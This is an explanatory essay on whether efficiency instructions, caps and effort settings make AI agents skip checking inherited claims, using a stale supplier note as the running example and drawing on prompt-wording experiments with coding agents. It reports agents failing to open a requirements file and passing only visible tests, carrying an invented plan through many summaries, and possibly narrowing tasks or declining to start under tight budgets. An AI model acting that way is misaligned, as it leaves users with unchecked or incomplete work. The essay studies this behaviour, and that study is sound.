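# Do instructions to work quickly stop AI agents from checking earlier work?

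## Inherited claims, and the instructions that tell agents to be quick

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as file readers, web searches and test runs. Long jobs often outlast a single session, so an agent often starts from a summary, a list of decisions or a stored memory left by an earlier session or another agent. This material can be wrong or out of date, and finding that out takes extra steps. Agents tend to work under some pressure to avoid extra steps, since each one takes time and money. It isn't obvious whether agents check less of what they inherit when someone hurries them, or whether it matters if they do, so both questions need to be tested.

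Suppose a company's agent has to choose a supplier for a batch of components. It starts with notes that include the line "vendor B is barred for late deliveries", which an earlier session wrote from a delivery report and linked to that report. The purchasing department has since corrected the report, because the late shipments belonged to another vendor, but nobody updated the note. Vendor B is the cheapest supplier on the list, and it delivers on time.

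### What a step costs

The software around the model, known as the harness, runs the agent in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing its instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until a reply contains no tool request. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its own agent software, an agent repairs failing tests in four turns. It runs the tests in the first turn, reads two files in the second, edits the code and re-runs the tests in the third, and reports the result in the fourth.

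Because the harness resends the history on each call, the prompt grows with every tool result. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word, and they charge much less for history that the system has cached from the previous call. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, write the bill for a task as a sum over all its model requests:

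C = Σ (p_U·U + p_R·R + p_W·W + p_O·O) + C_tool

U is the fresh input in a request, R is the history read from the cache, W is the text written to the cache, and O is the model's output. Each p is the matching price, and C_tool is the charge for using the tools.

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 coding-agent sessions from 43 developers for *TraceLab*. An average request took 8.8 model calls, 10.8 tool calls and 4.3 minutes, and re-reading history made up 59.5% of the total cost. In the median step, the model read about 119,000 tokens of cached history and 875 new tokens, and wrote 214. At the list prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* ($0.20 per million tokens for cache reads, $8 for input, $40 for output), a step of that size would cost roughly four cents, and at the average pace it would take about half a minute.

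Opening one delivery report is cheap. But if the supplier agent inherits two hundred notes and opens the record behind each, one at a time, it would spend about $8 and an hour and forty minutes before comparing any quotations. The median session in the TraceLab data cost 61 cents in total. People therefore have some reason to tell agents to work quickly, since re-checking everything would be too slow and expensive.

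### How a claim outlives its evidence

An agent can inherit claims from its own earlier work. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so when a conversation nears that limit, the harness "compacts" it by replacing older messages with something shorter, often a written summary. Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 9.7% of their sessions, and those sessions averaged 3.7. An agent can also inherit claims from subagents, helper agents that do part of the work. In Anthropic's software, a subagent returns only its final response, so the main agent gets the conclusion without the transcript behind it. Many systems also keep a memory store, from which a session can load entries that an earlier one wrote weeks before.

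All of these save tokens by passing on the conclusion without the evidence. An *inherited claim* is a statement that an agent receives in this way and did not establish itself. The *source record* is the evidence from which the claim was derived, and a *provenance link* is a pointer back to that evidence. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) points out that the link stays correct even when the claim no longer holds. The note about vendor B did come from that delivery report, but a newer record has since withdrawn the report's content, which makes the note a *stale claim*. The note would be worded identically if the report still stood, so an agent cannot tell from the wording that the claim is stale.

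A link also doesn't prove that the evidence ever justified the claim. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, separate the records that influenced an action from the records that support it, and note that a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes an agent that went through 138 compactions while auditing 64 files in sixteen phases. Late in the run, it was working on a "Phase 52" covering files 203 to 206, having skipped two of the real phases, and its summaries had passed the invented plan along uncorrected. This one extreme run can't show how often such things happen, but it does show that a claim can survive dozens of summaries without being tested.

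*Re-verification* means checking an inherited claim against evidence before relying on it. For vendor B, this would take only a step or two. The agent follows the link and requests the delivery report, which the archive returns with a notice that a later record has replaced it. The agent reads the correction, sees that the reason for barring vendor B no longer holds, and puts it back on the list. Ideally, the agent also fixes the note so that the next session doesn't have to repeat the work. Re-verification could take longer in an untidy archive, where the agent might have to look for the correction in somebody's email.

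If the agent skips all this, it leaves out vendor B, orders from vendor A at a higher price, and finishes without an error message or a failed test. Then it writes its own summary, which lists vendor B as excluded for late deliveries. The next session finds the claim in two places, and the second looks like confirmation of the first.

Not every stale note needs checking. If vendor B does not make the component, its delivery record is irrelevant. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) state formally in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that a check is worth making only if it can change what the agent does next.

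### Four kinds of pressure

"Telling an agent to be quick" covers several mechanisms that work quite differently, and people often lump them together.

The most familiar way to tell an agent to be quick is an *efficiency directive*, an instruction in the prompt to save time, tokens, tool calls or words. Some vendors have shipped such lines in their own products. *SlimSearcher* (2026), a study of web-searching agents, tested one that began "Minimize the number of tokens you use and the number of tool calls". Weinberger and Hozez tested a more careful kind, the *bounded-efficiency prompt*, which specifies the scope of the task, calls for the smallest sufficient change and gives a rule for when to stop. An agent with either prompt can still open the delivery report, so the prompt's effect depends on how the model interprets it. A model could reasonably interpret "Be brief" as a request for a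 short reply, few tool calls, or both.

A hard cap is enforced outside the model. Anthropic's software lets a developer limit the number of turns, and in the test-repair example a limit of two would have ended the run before the agent edited any code. Anthropic's *Session budgets* limit spending instead. Once it reaches a set dollar amount, the platform issues no new model requests until someone changes or removes the budget. A model that does not know about the cap has no reason to work differently, and if it reaches the cap, it never does any check it had left for the end. If the prompt also mentions the limit, the agent can ration its steps, and then both the cap and the wording affect the run.

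Anthropic's *Task budgets* are countdowns that the model sees and may overrun, so despite the name they are closer to worded instructions than to caps. They can still have a strong effect. Anthropic warns that if the budget is clearly too small for the job, the model may narrow the task drastically, stop early or decline to start.

The *effort setting* is a control outside the prompt's wording that sets how much a model reasons before it acts. Anthropic's *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, it also governs how many files the model reads and how much it verifies. For one small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, the company warns that the lowest setting makes a skipped search or check more likely in long agent prompts. A developer who moves from Claude Opus 5 to the newer Claude Opus 5.5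 can lower the effort by accident if requests omit the setting, because the default drops one level, from high to medium. These are a vendor's descriptions of its own products, and they don't include rates of skipped checks.

Pressure to work quickly is hardest to see when it comes from training. Developers can reward a model for finishing in fewer steps or penalise it for long answers, and the model carries the resulting habits into every later task. The buyer of a supplier agent might read its whole prompt, find no mention of speed, and still have an agent that hurries. The effect depends largely on what else the reward contains. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes a scoring rubric for coding agents with one scale for efficient tool use and another for verifying results without a reminder. A reward based only on the first scale would give the agent no credit for checking.

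Habits learned in training can also persist despite instructions in the prompt. *SlimSearcher* tried several efficiency directives on an agent that had learned long-winded habits in earlier training, and on long tasks the directives did not override them. This is mild evidence that such directives are harmless, because an instruction that fails to make an agent economical is also unlikely to make it careless, at least for that model and those tasks.

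These pressures interact, so their effects cannot be studied separately and added up. Weinberger and Hozez applied the same effort-control logic to the same model and tasks in two harnesses, and it cut costs by about 19% in one and 75% in the other. Someone who watches a single agent skip a check therefore cannot tell which pressure was responsible, or whether any was.

### What happens to the checks

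Suppose the supplier agent, with no instruction to be quick, opens vendor A's price list three times and vendor B's delivery report once. Reopening the unchanged price list is *redundant verification*, which means repeating a check when nothing has changed since it last passed. The table uses invented numbers to show how pressure to be quick might affect these four checks.

| Effect of the pressure | Checks of A's price list | Checks of B's delivery report | Total | Stale note caught? |
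|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Removes redundant checks | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Removes the needed check | 2 | 0 | 2 | No |
| Moves checks to the wrong claim | 4 | 0 | 4 | No |

The total number of checks doesn't measure safety. An agent that makes only two can save time without harm or make a serious mistake, depending on which ones it skips, and an agent that makes four can look thorough but still miss the only check that mattered.

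All three effects have some counterpart in real data. Agents certainly do some unnecessary work. In the worst loop that Weinberger and Hozez observed, an agent re-ran a test suite six times after it had already passed. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt 500 software problems four times each. In the more expensive runs of the same problem, agents went back to view and edit the same files more often, while accuracy levelled off at intermediate cost. But some apparent waste is useful. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent used extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

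Weinberger and Hozez report a small but clear case of an agent skipping a needed check. On a task with an ambiguous specification, the agent failed in three of five runs with their bounded-efficiency prompt and in none of five without it. In the failed runs, it had not consulted a requirements file in the repository. Five runs per group is very few, and the same prompt did not reduce final validation on well-specified tasks.

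Misdirected checks are the least intuitive of the three. Nakayashiki gave agents six inherited memories and let them inspect the records behind two. Every agent used both checks, but only about one episode in five included a check on a constraint that read as settled. When that constraint was out of date, agents still followed it in roughly three decisions out of four. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) describes related work in which agents mostly checked memories that supported the plan they already had. An agent with this habit that leaned towards vendor A would check vendor A's prices and stock but never open the file on vendor B.

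### The question in exact form

An experiment could test this by giving one agent the same task, with the same wrong inherited claim, many times with an instruction to work quickly and many times without it. The model, the harness and everything else would stay the same. Let p₀ be the share of runs without the instruction in which the agent catches the error before acting on it, and p₁ the share with the instruction. The question is whether p₁ is lower than p₀, and by how much.

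Catching the error takes two things. The agent has to open the right record, and then it has to act on what it finds there:

P(caught) = P(opens the record) × P(acts on the correction, given that it opened the record)

In Nakayashiki's first run, agents that chose to open the critical record decided in line with the correction in all 32 cases, compared with 2 of 118 for agents that did not choose it. Opening the right record will not always be enough. Wang, Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark of invalidated memories on which the best model scored only 55.2% even with the updated evidence already retrieved. A hurried agent could similarly open the delivery report but skim past the correction.

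The answer also depends on how careful the agent already was. Those 118 misses came from 150 episodes, and no efficiency directive caused them, though the agents could make only two checks. If an agent already leaves most of its inherited notes unopened, an instruction to hurry can't reduce its checking much further. An experiment on such an agent could find no difference between p₀ and p₁ even if the same instruction would substantially reduce checking by a more careful one.

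## When checking an inherited claim is worth what it costs

An agent that checks less when someone hurries it may be making a mistake or saving money. Which it is depends on what the missing checks were worth. Suppose an inherited claim has a chance p of being wrong (a different quantity from p₀ and p₁ above), and acting on the error would cost L. An agent that relies on the claim without looking faces an expected loss of p × L. A check costs c, and if there is an error, it catches it with probability d. An agent that checks pays c for certain and still faces an expected loss of p × (1 − d) × L from errors that slip through. Checking is therefore cheaper overall when

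p × d × L > c

Here d covers every step that must succeed once the agent decides to check, including finding the right record, understanding it and acting on the correction.

The left side is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, which is the expected result of deciding with the information minus the expected result of deciding without it. Ronald Howard illustrated the idea in 1966 with a construction company bidding for a contract, and asked how much it should pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid. The answer depends on how much better the company could bid if it knew. Likewise, L is zero for a claim that could not change the agent's decision. *Value of Information* (2026) uses this measure to decide when an agent should ask its user a question, because the measure accounts for the stakes of the decision.

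The formula leaves out the chance that a check makes things worse. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gave seven models a web search tool for factual questions. Searching helped on average, but four of the models made redundant calls and did worse. An agent could also misread a record and throw out a sound claim. If a check leads it to throw out a sound claim with probability f, and that mistake does harm M, the value of the check falls by (1 − p) × f × M, which can matter even when f is small because most claims are sound.

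### The price of one check

For the note about vendor B, let p be 0.08, d 0.9 and L $400, the amount the company would overpay by ordering from vendor A. Let c be $2. A single step costs only about four cents, but $2 allows for a search through an untidy archive and for the delay. The check is then worth

0.08 × 0.9 × $400 = $28.80

which is more than fourteen times its cost. Dividing c by d × L gives the threshold for p, here about 0.6%. The agent should check unless it is more than 99.4% sure that the note is right.

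Factories face a similar choice with parts from suppliers. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes the "all-or-none rule" of the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming. Under this rule, a factory should inspect every part if the fraction of defective parts is above the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one, and inspect none if it is below. This is the same threshold with d set to 1. But Deming's rule assumes that the factory tests every finished product and that a bad part always makes the product fail, so the factory finds its own mistakes and pays for them. The supplier agent has no final test that would reveal that it left out vendor B.

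Suppose the agent's objective counts only 5% of the loss. The same $2 check is now worth only $1.44 to the agent, so the agent skips it, and the threshold for p rises to about 11%. The company still stands to lose $400. The objective could count this little of the loss if a grader in training noticed the wrong supplier in only one run out of twenty. The same thing could happen without a grader, if the $400 builds up as $20 on each of twenty orders and a new session places each order. A session that considers only its own order would correctly calculate that a $2 check isn't worth making. All twenty sessions would skip it, and the company would face an expected loss of $32, most of which one check could have prevented.

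Overestimating the cost of a check has the same effect as underestimating the loss from an error. An agent that counts the full $400 loss but treats each check as if it cost $40 also has a threshold of 11%. Someone who sees only which checks an agent makes can't tell which mistake it is making.

### Ten claims instead of one

Most tasks rest on more than one inherited claim. If an agent relies on ten unchecked claims, each with an independent 8% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. Checking all ten costs $20 and leaves each with a 0.8% chance of still being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong then falls to about 8%, roughly the same as for a single unchecked claim.

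If any one error would spoil the whole job, the value of each check also depends on how many of the others the agent makes. Suppose a spoiled job costs $400, however many errors it contains. An agent gains about $27 from a tenth check if it has made the other nine, but only about $13.60 if it has skipped them, because one of those unchecked claims will probably spoil the job anyway. Valuing each check separately ignores this effect, which gives an agent that has already skipped checks less reason to make the remaining ones.

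These figures hold only if the claims go wrong independently, and inherited claims often don't. If all ten claims came from the same delivery report, they could all go stale together. The chance of at least one error would then be 8% instead of 57%, but all ten claims would be wrong when it happened. The average number of errors is 0.8 either way. Checking becomes much more worthwhile, since opening one report tests all ten claims. But agreement among the ten is no evidence that they are correct. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that a second source could get a false claim admitted to a shared memory even when that source was a perfect copy of the first.

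The checker can share errors with the claim's author too, and this lowers d. It is a particular danger when the "check" consists of asking a second model whether a claim looks right. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that two models both accept as

e₁e₂ + r √(e₁(1 − e₁)) √(e₂(1 − e₂))

where e₁ and e₂ are the shares that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the first model accepts 5% of false claims and the second 10%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%, so the second model exposes nine-tenths of the first one's mistakes. If the second makes every mistake that the first makes, both accept 5% and it exposes none. So d could be anywhere between 0.9 and 0 without any change in how accurate either model is.

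Gorbett and colleagues used classifiers that read the models' internal activations, and measured average correlations of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. With the error rates above, d would be about 0.43 within a family and 0.56 between families. In their data, choosing a checker from another family reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and the models' individual accuracy mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

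Having more models check a claim doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared errors were more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Unlike asking another model, opening the source record adds evidence that neither model wrote.

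### Which claims to check first

When the budget won't cover every worthwhile check, the agent should rank claims by p × d × L / c, the expected loss prevented per dollar spent on checking, and start with the highest. The table uses invented numbers for the supplier agent, with d at 0.9 throughout.

| Claim | p | L | c | Value of check | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor B is barred for late deliveries | 8% | $400 | $2 | $28.80 | 14.4 |
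| Vendor A has the parts in stock | 5% | $100 | $1 | $4.50 | 4.5 |
| Vendor A's price is the same as last week | 1% | $300 | $1 | $2.70 | 2.7 |
| Vendor C's parts failed a safety test | 2% | $1,000 | $10 | $18.00 | 1.8 |
| Vendor A's address, confirmed a minute ago, is right | 0.1% | $300 | $1 | $0.27 | 0.27 |

Suppose the agent plans to buy from vendor A and has $2 to spend on checks. If it ranks claims by their relevance to that plan, it will check vendor A's stock and price, and those two checks together are worth $7.20. Opening vendor B's file costs the same and is worth four times as much. The note about vendor B looks irrelevant only because the agent relied on it when it left vendor B out of the plan.

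Following the ranking can lead to a worse set of checks when single checks take up a large part of the budget. With $12, an agent working down the list would make the first three checks, worth $36, and have $8 left, too little for the safety test. Checking vendors B and C instead would use the whole budget and be worth $46.80. This problem disappears when every check uses the same amount of the budget, as in Nakayashiki's experiments, where each inspection used one request. The agent then does best by checking the claims with the highest p × d × L.

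The table also shows when an efficiency directive does harm. A check is worth making if its value per dollar is above 1, so a directive that removes only the check of vendor A's address saves money and loses almost nothing. If a directive made the agent treat every check as three times as expensive, the agent would also skip the checks on vendor A's price and vendor C's safety test, which together cost $11 and are worth $20.70. If the agent treated checks as twenty times as expensive, it would skip them all, including the one on vendor B.

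If an agent drops its least valuable checks first, mild time pressure does limited damage. It might even improve an agent that was opening more files than it needed. The danger is greater when missed errors would harm someone who uses the work later, because the agent may already undervalue checking before anyone tells it to hurry.

### Audits and shortcuts among people

Economists have mostly studied costly checks in cases where the person who makes a claim could gain by lying. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers an investor and a firm, where only the firm knows how well its project did unless it pays for an audit. Without an audit, the payment can't depend on the project's return, since the firm would always report whatever let it pay least. Under fixed rules, the best contract is a flat payment with no audit when returns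 are good, and an audit when the return falls below some cut-off. This is much like a bond, where a costly investigation follows only if the firm defaults. Townsend then shows that random audits can do better than the fixed rule, because the chance of an audit can keep the firm honest at lower cost. That argument doesn't carry over to stale notes, which won't become more accurate because somebody might check them, though it could apply to an agent whose reports affect its reward. Like the threshold rule, Townsend's contract deliberately leaves some claims unchecked. His model assumes that audits always reveal the truth, which for agents would mean a d of 1. Haubrich (1995), in *Imperfect State Verification and Financial Contracting*, notes that standard work in the field generally makes the same assumption.

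In *The ETTO Principle*, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel (2013) argues that people and organisations practically always trade the time and effort they spend preparing an activity against what they spend doing it. He calls this the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, and holds that nobody can maximise both at once. His list of common shortcuts includes "Has been checked by someone else", which is close to what an agent does when it trusts an earlier session's summary. He considers making the trade-off "never wrong in itself", since it usually works, and says people tend to demand thoroughness only after efficiency has led to a bad result. Elsewhere he suggests insisting on thoroughness at critical transitions between parts of a system. A handover between two agent sessions could be one of these.

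*Understanding and using the ETTO principle* (Hounsgaard, 2018) describes how this shortcut can spread through a chain of people. A general practitioner read only the headings of CT scan reports, expecting them to mention every finding that needed action. The hospital put only the main finding about suspected cancer in the heading and left incidental findings out of it. Physicians at a spine centre, who had to assess all referrals on the day they arrived, normally looked at the referral and the patient's age but not at the scan. They explained that the hospital and the general practitioner had already checked it.

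If two earlier checks actually covered a claim, and each independently caught 90% of errors, an 8% chance of error would fall to 0.08%. At the stakes of the vendor B example, a third check would then be worth about 29 cents, and skipping it would be sensible. If neither earlier check covered the claim, the third is still worth $28.80. The person or agent at the end of the chain can do this arithmetic correctly and still make the wrong decision by using the wrong value for p, the chance that the claim is wrong.

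### Doubtful numbers and imperfect calculators

Agents seldom know p. They can't tell from a note's wording whether it is stale, and Nakayashiki makes no claim about how common stale memories are outside the experiments. Past checks are an imperfect guide because a single run doesn't show what would have happened without the check. For this reason, *ToolGate* (2026), which trains a controller to decide when a vision agent should call its tools, uses an approximate measure of which calls were decisive.

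An agent also can't simply rely on its own confidence. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, how confident it was in its answers to questions about obscure facts. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.618 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling the confidence ratings with data from earlier questions reduced the gap to 0.029. The test concerned the model's own knowledge, and a model may judge inherited notes better or worse.

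L can be even harder to estimate, since it depends on who will use the result and how long an error will go unnoticed, but rough numbers are often enough. The check on vendor B would still be worthwhile even if the agent had overestimated the expected loss by a factor of fourteen, but for vendor C's safety test, an overestimate by a factor of two would reverse the decision.

Even with good estimates, an agent may not make the best choice about when to check. Ding and colleagues tested this with a game in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The agent can commit to a box or look inside one first, which multiplies the eventual reward by a known factor below one. The best policy is to commit once the chance that a box holds the prize exceeds that factor, and otherwise to look in the likeliest box. Qwen3-8B followed this policy in 94% of games when its prompt included the probabilities, and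 in 23% when it did not, partly because no player could reliably find the best policy without them. But with the probabilities provided and its reasoning turned off, the model followed the policy in only 20% of games. A low effort setting could therefore stop an agent from working out which checks to keep, as well as cutting some of the checks.

Training with a reward that penalised tests and code runs didn't reliably produce a model that minimised its total penalty either. In a file-reading task, the trained model always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, whether the penalty for a test was small or large compared with the penalty for running the code. An agent with such a fixed habit isn't applying a threshold, so the formula can't predict which checks it would drop under pressure, though it can still show what those checks are worth.

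## Experiments that change the wording of a coding agent's instructions

The formula shows which checks an agent should keep when told to hurry. Experiments that change only the wording of the agent's instructions can help show which checks it actually keeps. Coding tasks suit these experiments because tests can determine whether the agent succeeded, and the harness can record every file the agent opened and every command it ran.

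Weinberger and Hozez ran a large experiment of this kind. Both work for PointFive, which sells TokenShift, a product that it says cuts the token costs of coding agents by 10% to 20% "with no performance hit" (PointFive, 2026). The company benefits if its customers believe that agents waste a lot of money and that trimming the waste is harmless. Weinberger and Hozez fixed their main hypotheses, metrics and thresholds before they looked at any results, and they published their prompts, code and data. This limits how far PointFive's commercial interest could have shaped the findings, and the finding that matters most for inherited claims goes against that interest.

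### Eighteen ways to ask for the same fix

The benchmark has 24 small tasks in Python, JavaScript and Go. In each one, the agent gets a broken program, a description of the fix and some visible tests that fail until the program works. Weinberger and Hozez judge the result with a separate set of hidden tests. In one of the easiest tasks, a shop's discount function returns the size of the discount instead of the reduced price. The standard prompt names the file to change, describes a correct result, gives the command that runs the tests, and ends with "Stop when the tests pass."

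Weinberger and Hozez wrote 18 versions of the prompt, including the standard one. Some add an instruction to the standard text, and others remove or muddle part of it. They started with six large open-weight models, which anyone can download, and later added a seventh, Kimi-K3, and Claude Sonnet 5. The models worked in two harnesses, Claude Code and a much leaner one called PI.DEV, and produced 4,644 valid runs. Weinberger and Hozez identified the most wasteful prompts on 16 tasks, then retested them on eight others they had held back, to avoid being misled by flukes.

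The bounded-efficiency prompt tells the agent to work efficiently and start with the failing test and the most likely files. The agent should "inspect additional files only when evidence requires it", make the smallest sufficient change, run the relevant tests, and "stop as soon as the acceptance criteria pass".

### Efficiency wording on clear tasks

On well-specified tasks, this wording did not make agents less careful. The median change was zero for both error diagnosis and final validation, and the tool-call records show no detectable change in tests or edits. Five of the six original models used about as much reasoning as they did with the standard prompt. The sixth, GLM-5.2, used about half as many reasoning tokens and solved just as many tasks. When Weinberger and Hozez rephrased the advice in five ways for three models, reasoning fell by between 7% and 15%.

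A smaller follow-up used tasks on which the agent was known to waste effort. In DeepSeek's harness, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes re-ran tests two or three times without changing anything in between. Adding an efficiency policy to the system prompt cut the average cost of a run by 23%, and all 15 runs still succeeded. This result is consistent with efficiency wording removing only redundant checks.

These results are the study's best evidence against the worry that efficiency wording makes agents careless. But they are a weak test of it, because the efficiency wording partly repeated the standard prompt, which already limited the agent to one part of the program and specified when to stop. The efficiency wording also included an instruction to run the tests, which would make the agent less likely to skip the step that "final validation" measures. An instruction to simply "be quick" would be a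 stronger test.

Only one of the 18 prompts explicitly asks for speed. It tells the agent to be extremely thorough but also to "finish as fast as possible and touch almost nothing". Models reasoned 5% more with this prompt than with the standard one. The two demands may have cancelled each other out, so it's hard to tell from this result how asking only for speed would affect reasoning.

The tasks also gave agents few chances to do harm by skipping a check. Each task involved fewer than four files, and agents solved nearly all the tasks. In one large set of runs with the standard prompt, 96.5% succeeded. Weinberger and Hozez calculate that at this success rate, their comparison of that prompt with another could not have detected a change smaller than about 2.8 percentage points.

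The only prompts that contained anything like a wrong inherited claim were those with a misleading hint, such as "we believe the problem is caused by the test fixtures". Models reasoned 2.6 times as much with these hints, and typically made one more assumption not grounded in the code. In one run, Kimi-K2.6 received a false hint about some rounding functions and listed it among the facts of the problem before reading the files. This is quite close to an agent accepting a stale note. However, the failing tests gave the agent a way to discover that the hint was wrong, and none of the prompts combined a hint with efficiency wording. An experiment that combined them would come much closer to measuring how often an agent catches an inherited error without an instruction to hurry (p₀) and with one (p₁).

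### Demands for certainty

Weinberger and Hozez also tested the opposite kind of instruction. Their certainty prompt tells the agent that it "must be absolutely confident in the result" and should re-verify the change repeatedly. All six original models did more redundant verification under this prompt. The median increases were one extra check of something already settled and about 1.75 extra tool calls after the tests had passed. In one run, GLM-5.2 noted that all three tests had passed, then set out to verify the same criteria again to be "absolutely confident".

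None of this improved the success rate. For Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, the certainty prompt multiplied output tokens by about four, but the confidence interval is wide (1.4 to 8.6) because there were so few runs.

So the wording of a prompt can at least increase how much an agent checks. But the extra checks were redundant and had almost no value. The certainty prompt told agents to re-verify their own change but didn't mention the information they had started with, so an agent could follow it fully without ever opening a delivery report.

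To see how redundant checks relate to cost, Weinberger and Hozez had a language model rate the redundant verification in each of 2,801 reasoning traces, without telling it which prompt the agent had received. Costs in the table are relative to the median run with no redundancy.

| Redundant verification | Runs | Median cost | Median tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,585 | 1.0 | 6 |
| Level 1 | 835 | 1.5 | 8 |
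| Level 2 | 168 | 2.4 | 9 |
| Level 3 or more | 213 | 18.3 | 15 |

The most redundant runs cost about 18 times as much as the clean ones and succeeded no more often. Between level 2 and level 3, the cost rises almost eightfold while the number of tool calls rises by only two thirds. These groups must therefore differ in something besides extra test runs, so the 18-fold difference can't be attributed to excessive checking alone.

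The harness is one likely explanation for the 18-fold difference, because the table pools runs from Claude Code and PI.DEV. Claude Code's fixed block of instructions and tool descriptions is 12 to 15 times as long as PI.DEV's, and Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per success on matched tasks. About half of its tool calls were test runs, compared with 22% in PI.DEV. If most of the highly redundant runs took place in Claude Code, the harness would account for much of the difference. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) likewise found that the kind and amount of waste varied between harnesses. When only the wording changed, the effect was smaller, with the certainty prompt increasing reasoning by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9 in the open-weight models.

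The ratings are also uncertain. Weinberger and Hozez compared their judge with a second model using kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.28 overall, which is poor, and between 0.55 and 0.68 on the ratings that mattered most for their hypotheses, including redundant verification. The original finding that efficiency wording left diagnosis unchanged depends partly on the same judge, but the counts of tests and tool calls do not.

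### The requirements file that nobody opened

In a separate campaign, Weinberger and Hozez gave eight new tasks to Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. They designed some so that the obvious fix would fail, and gave another an ambiguous specification. At low effort, both models solved all eight. The three failures mentioned earlier, in which the agent never opened the requirements file, were Sonnet 5's attempts at the ambiguous task with the bounded-efficiency wording. These attempts passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Sonnet 5 had no other failures in the campaign.

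The wording could have caused this. The agent begins with the failing test, as instructed, and edits the code until the visible tests pass. It should then stop, because it appears to have met the acceptance criteria. It may open more files if evidence requires it, but a passing test provides no such evidence. These instructions are sensible when the visible tests cover everything that matters. Here the tests missed something that mattered, and the agent could have learned that only by opening the file.

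For three failures in five runs against none in five, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.17. If three of the ten runs were going to fail whatever the wording, all three would fall in the same group one time in six. Testing eight tasks also made it more likely that at least one would show a split like this by chance. Five more runs per group with the same failure rates would have brought the p-value down to about 0.01, so confirming or refuting the result would take few additional runs.

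Even so, this result is the closest in the study to the situation of an agent with a stale note. The agent could open a record in one step that would have changed its work, but it had to decide for itself whether to do so. The efficiency wording made it less likely to open the record, if the result is real, and nothing visibly went wrong when it didn't. The case of Vendor B's delivery report has all of these features.

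The match isn't perfect, because the specification was incomplete rather than out of date. Unlike a stale note, an ambiguous instruction gives a careful agent some reason to look for more information, so the agent may do more checking that an efficiency instruction could remove.

The models also differed, as the finding of no change in diagnosis and validation came from open-weight models and the failures came from Sonnet 5. Weinberger and Hozez could not read Sonnet 5's reasoning, so they could tell that it had not opened the file but not why. They recommend that efficiency instructions include a requirement to inspect the repository whenever the specification is ambiguous. This seems sensible, although it only helps an agent that notices the ambiguity.

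### More effort on harder tasks

Because the small tasks were easy, Weinberger and Hozez also tested the effort setting on 25 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues. They chose issues whose known fix changed at least two files and 40 lines. Both models worked in Claude Code at three effort settings.

| Model | Effort | Tasks solved (of 25) | Cost per solved task |
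|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Low | 12 | $1.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | High | 19 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Extra high | 17 | $3.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Low | 17 | $0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | High | 18 | $1.89 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Extra high | 16 | $3.62 |

In Weinberger and Hozez's primary comparison, Sonnet 5 solved six tasks at extra high effort that it had failed at low effort, and failed one that it had solved at low effort. The difference was not statistically significant. When they repeated the runs, only three of the six gains recurred. In all three, the low-effort run had not completed the fix across the program's modules. In a secondary comparison, moving from low to high effort gained seven tasks and lost none (p = 0.016).

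An agent that repairs one module without looking at the others has in effect assumed that they need no change, which resembles relying on an unchecked claim. However, the effort setting changes how much a model thinks, searches and tests all at once, so these runs can't show whether Sonnet 5 skipped a check or failed to think of something.

Opus 5's results barely changed with the effort setting, and extra effort caused some problems. At the highest setting, one run widened the scope of its edit and broke tests that had previously passed, and another ran out of time without producing a fix. Lowering the effort setting can therefore make one model's results considerably worse while barely affecting another's, even on the same tasks and in the same harness.

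### What cost per successful task leaves out

Weinberger and Hozez argue that developers should judge efficiency by cost per successful task, which is the average cost of a run divided by the probability that it succeeds:

cost per success = E[C] / P(success)

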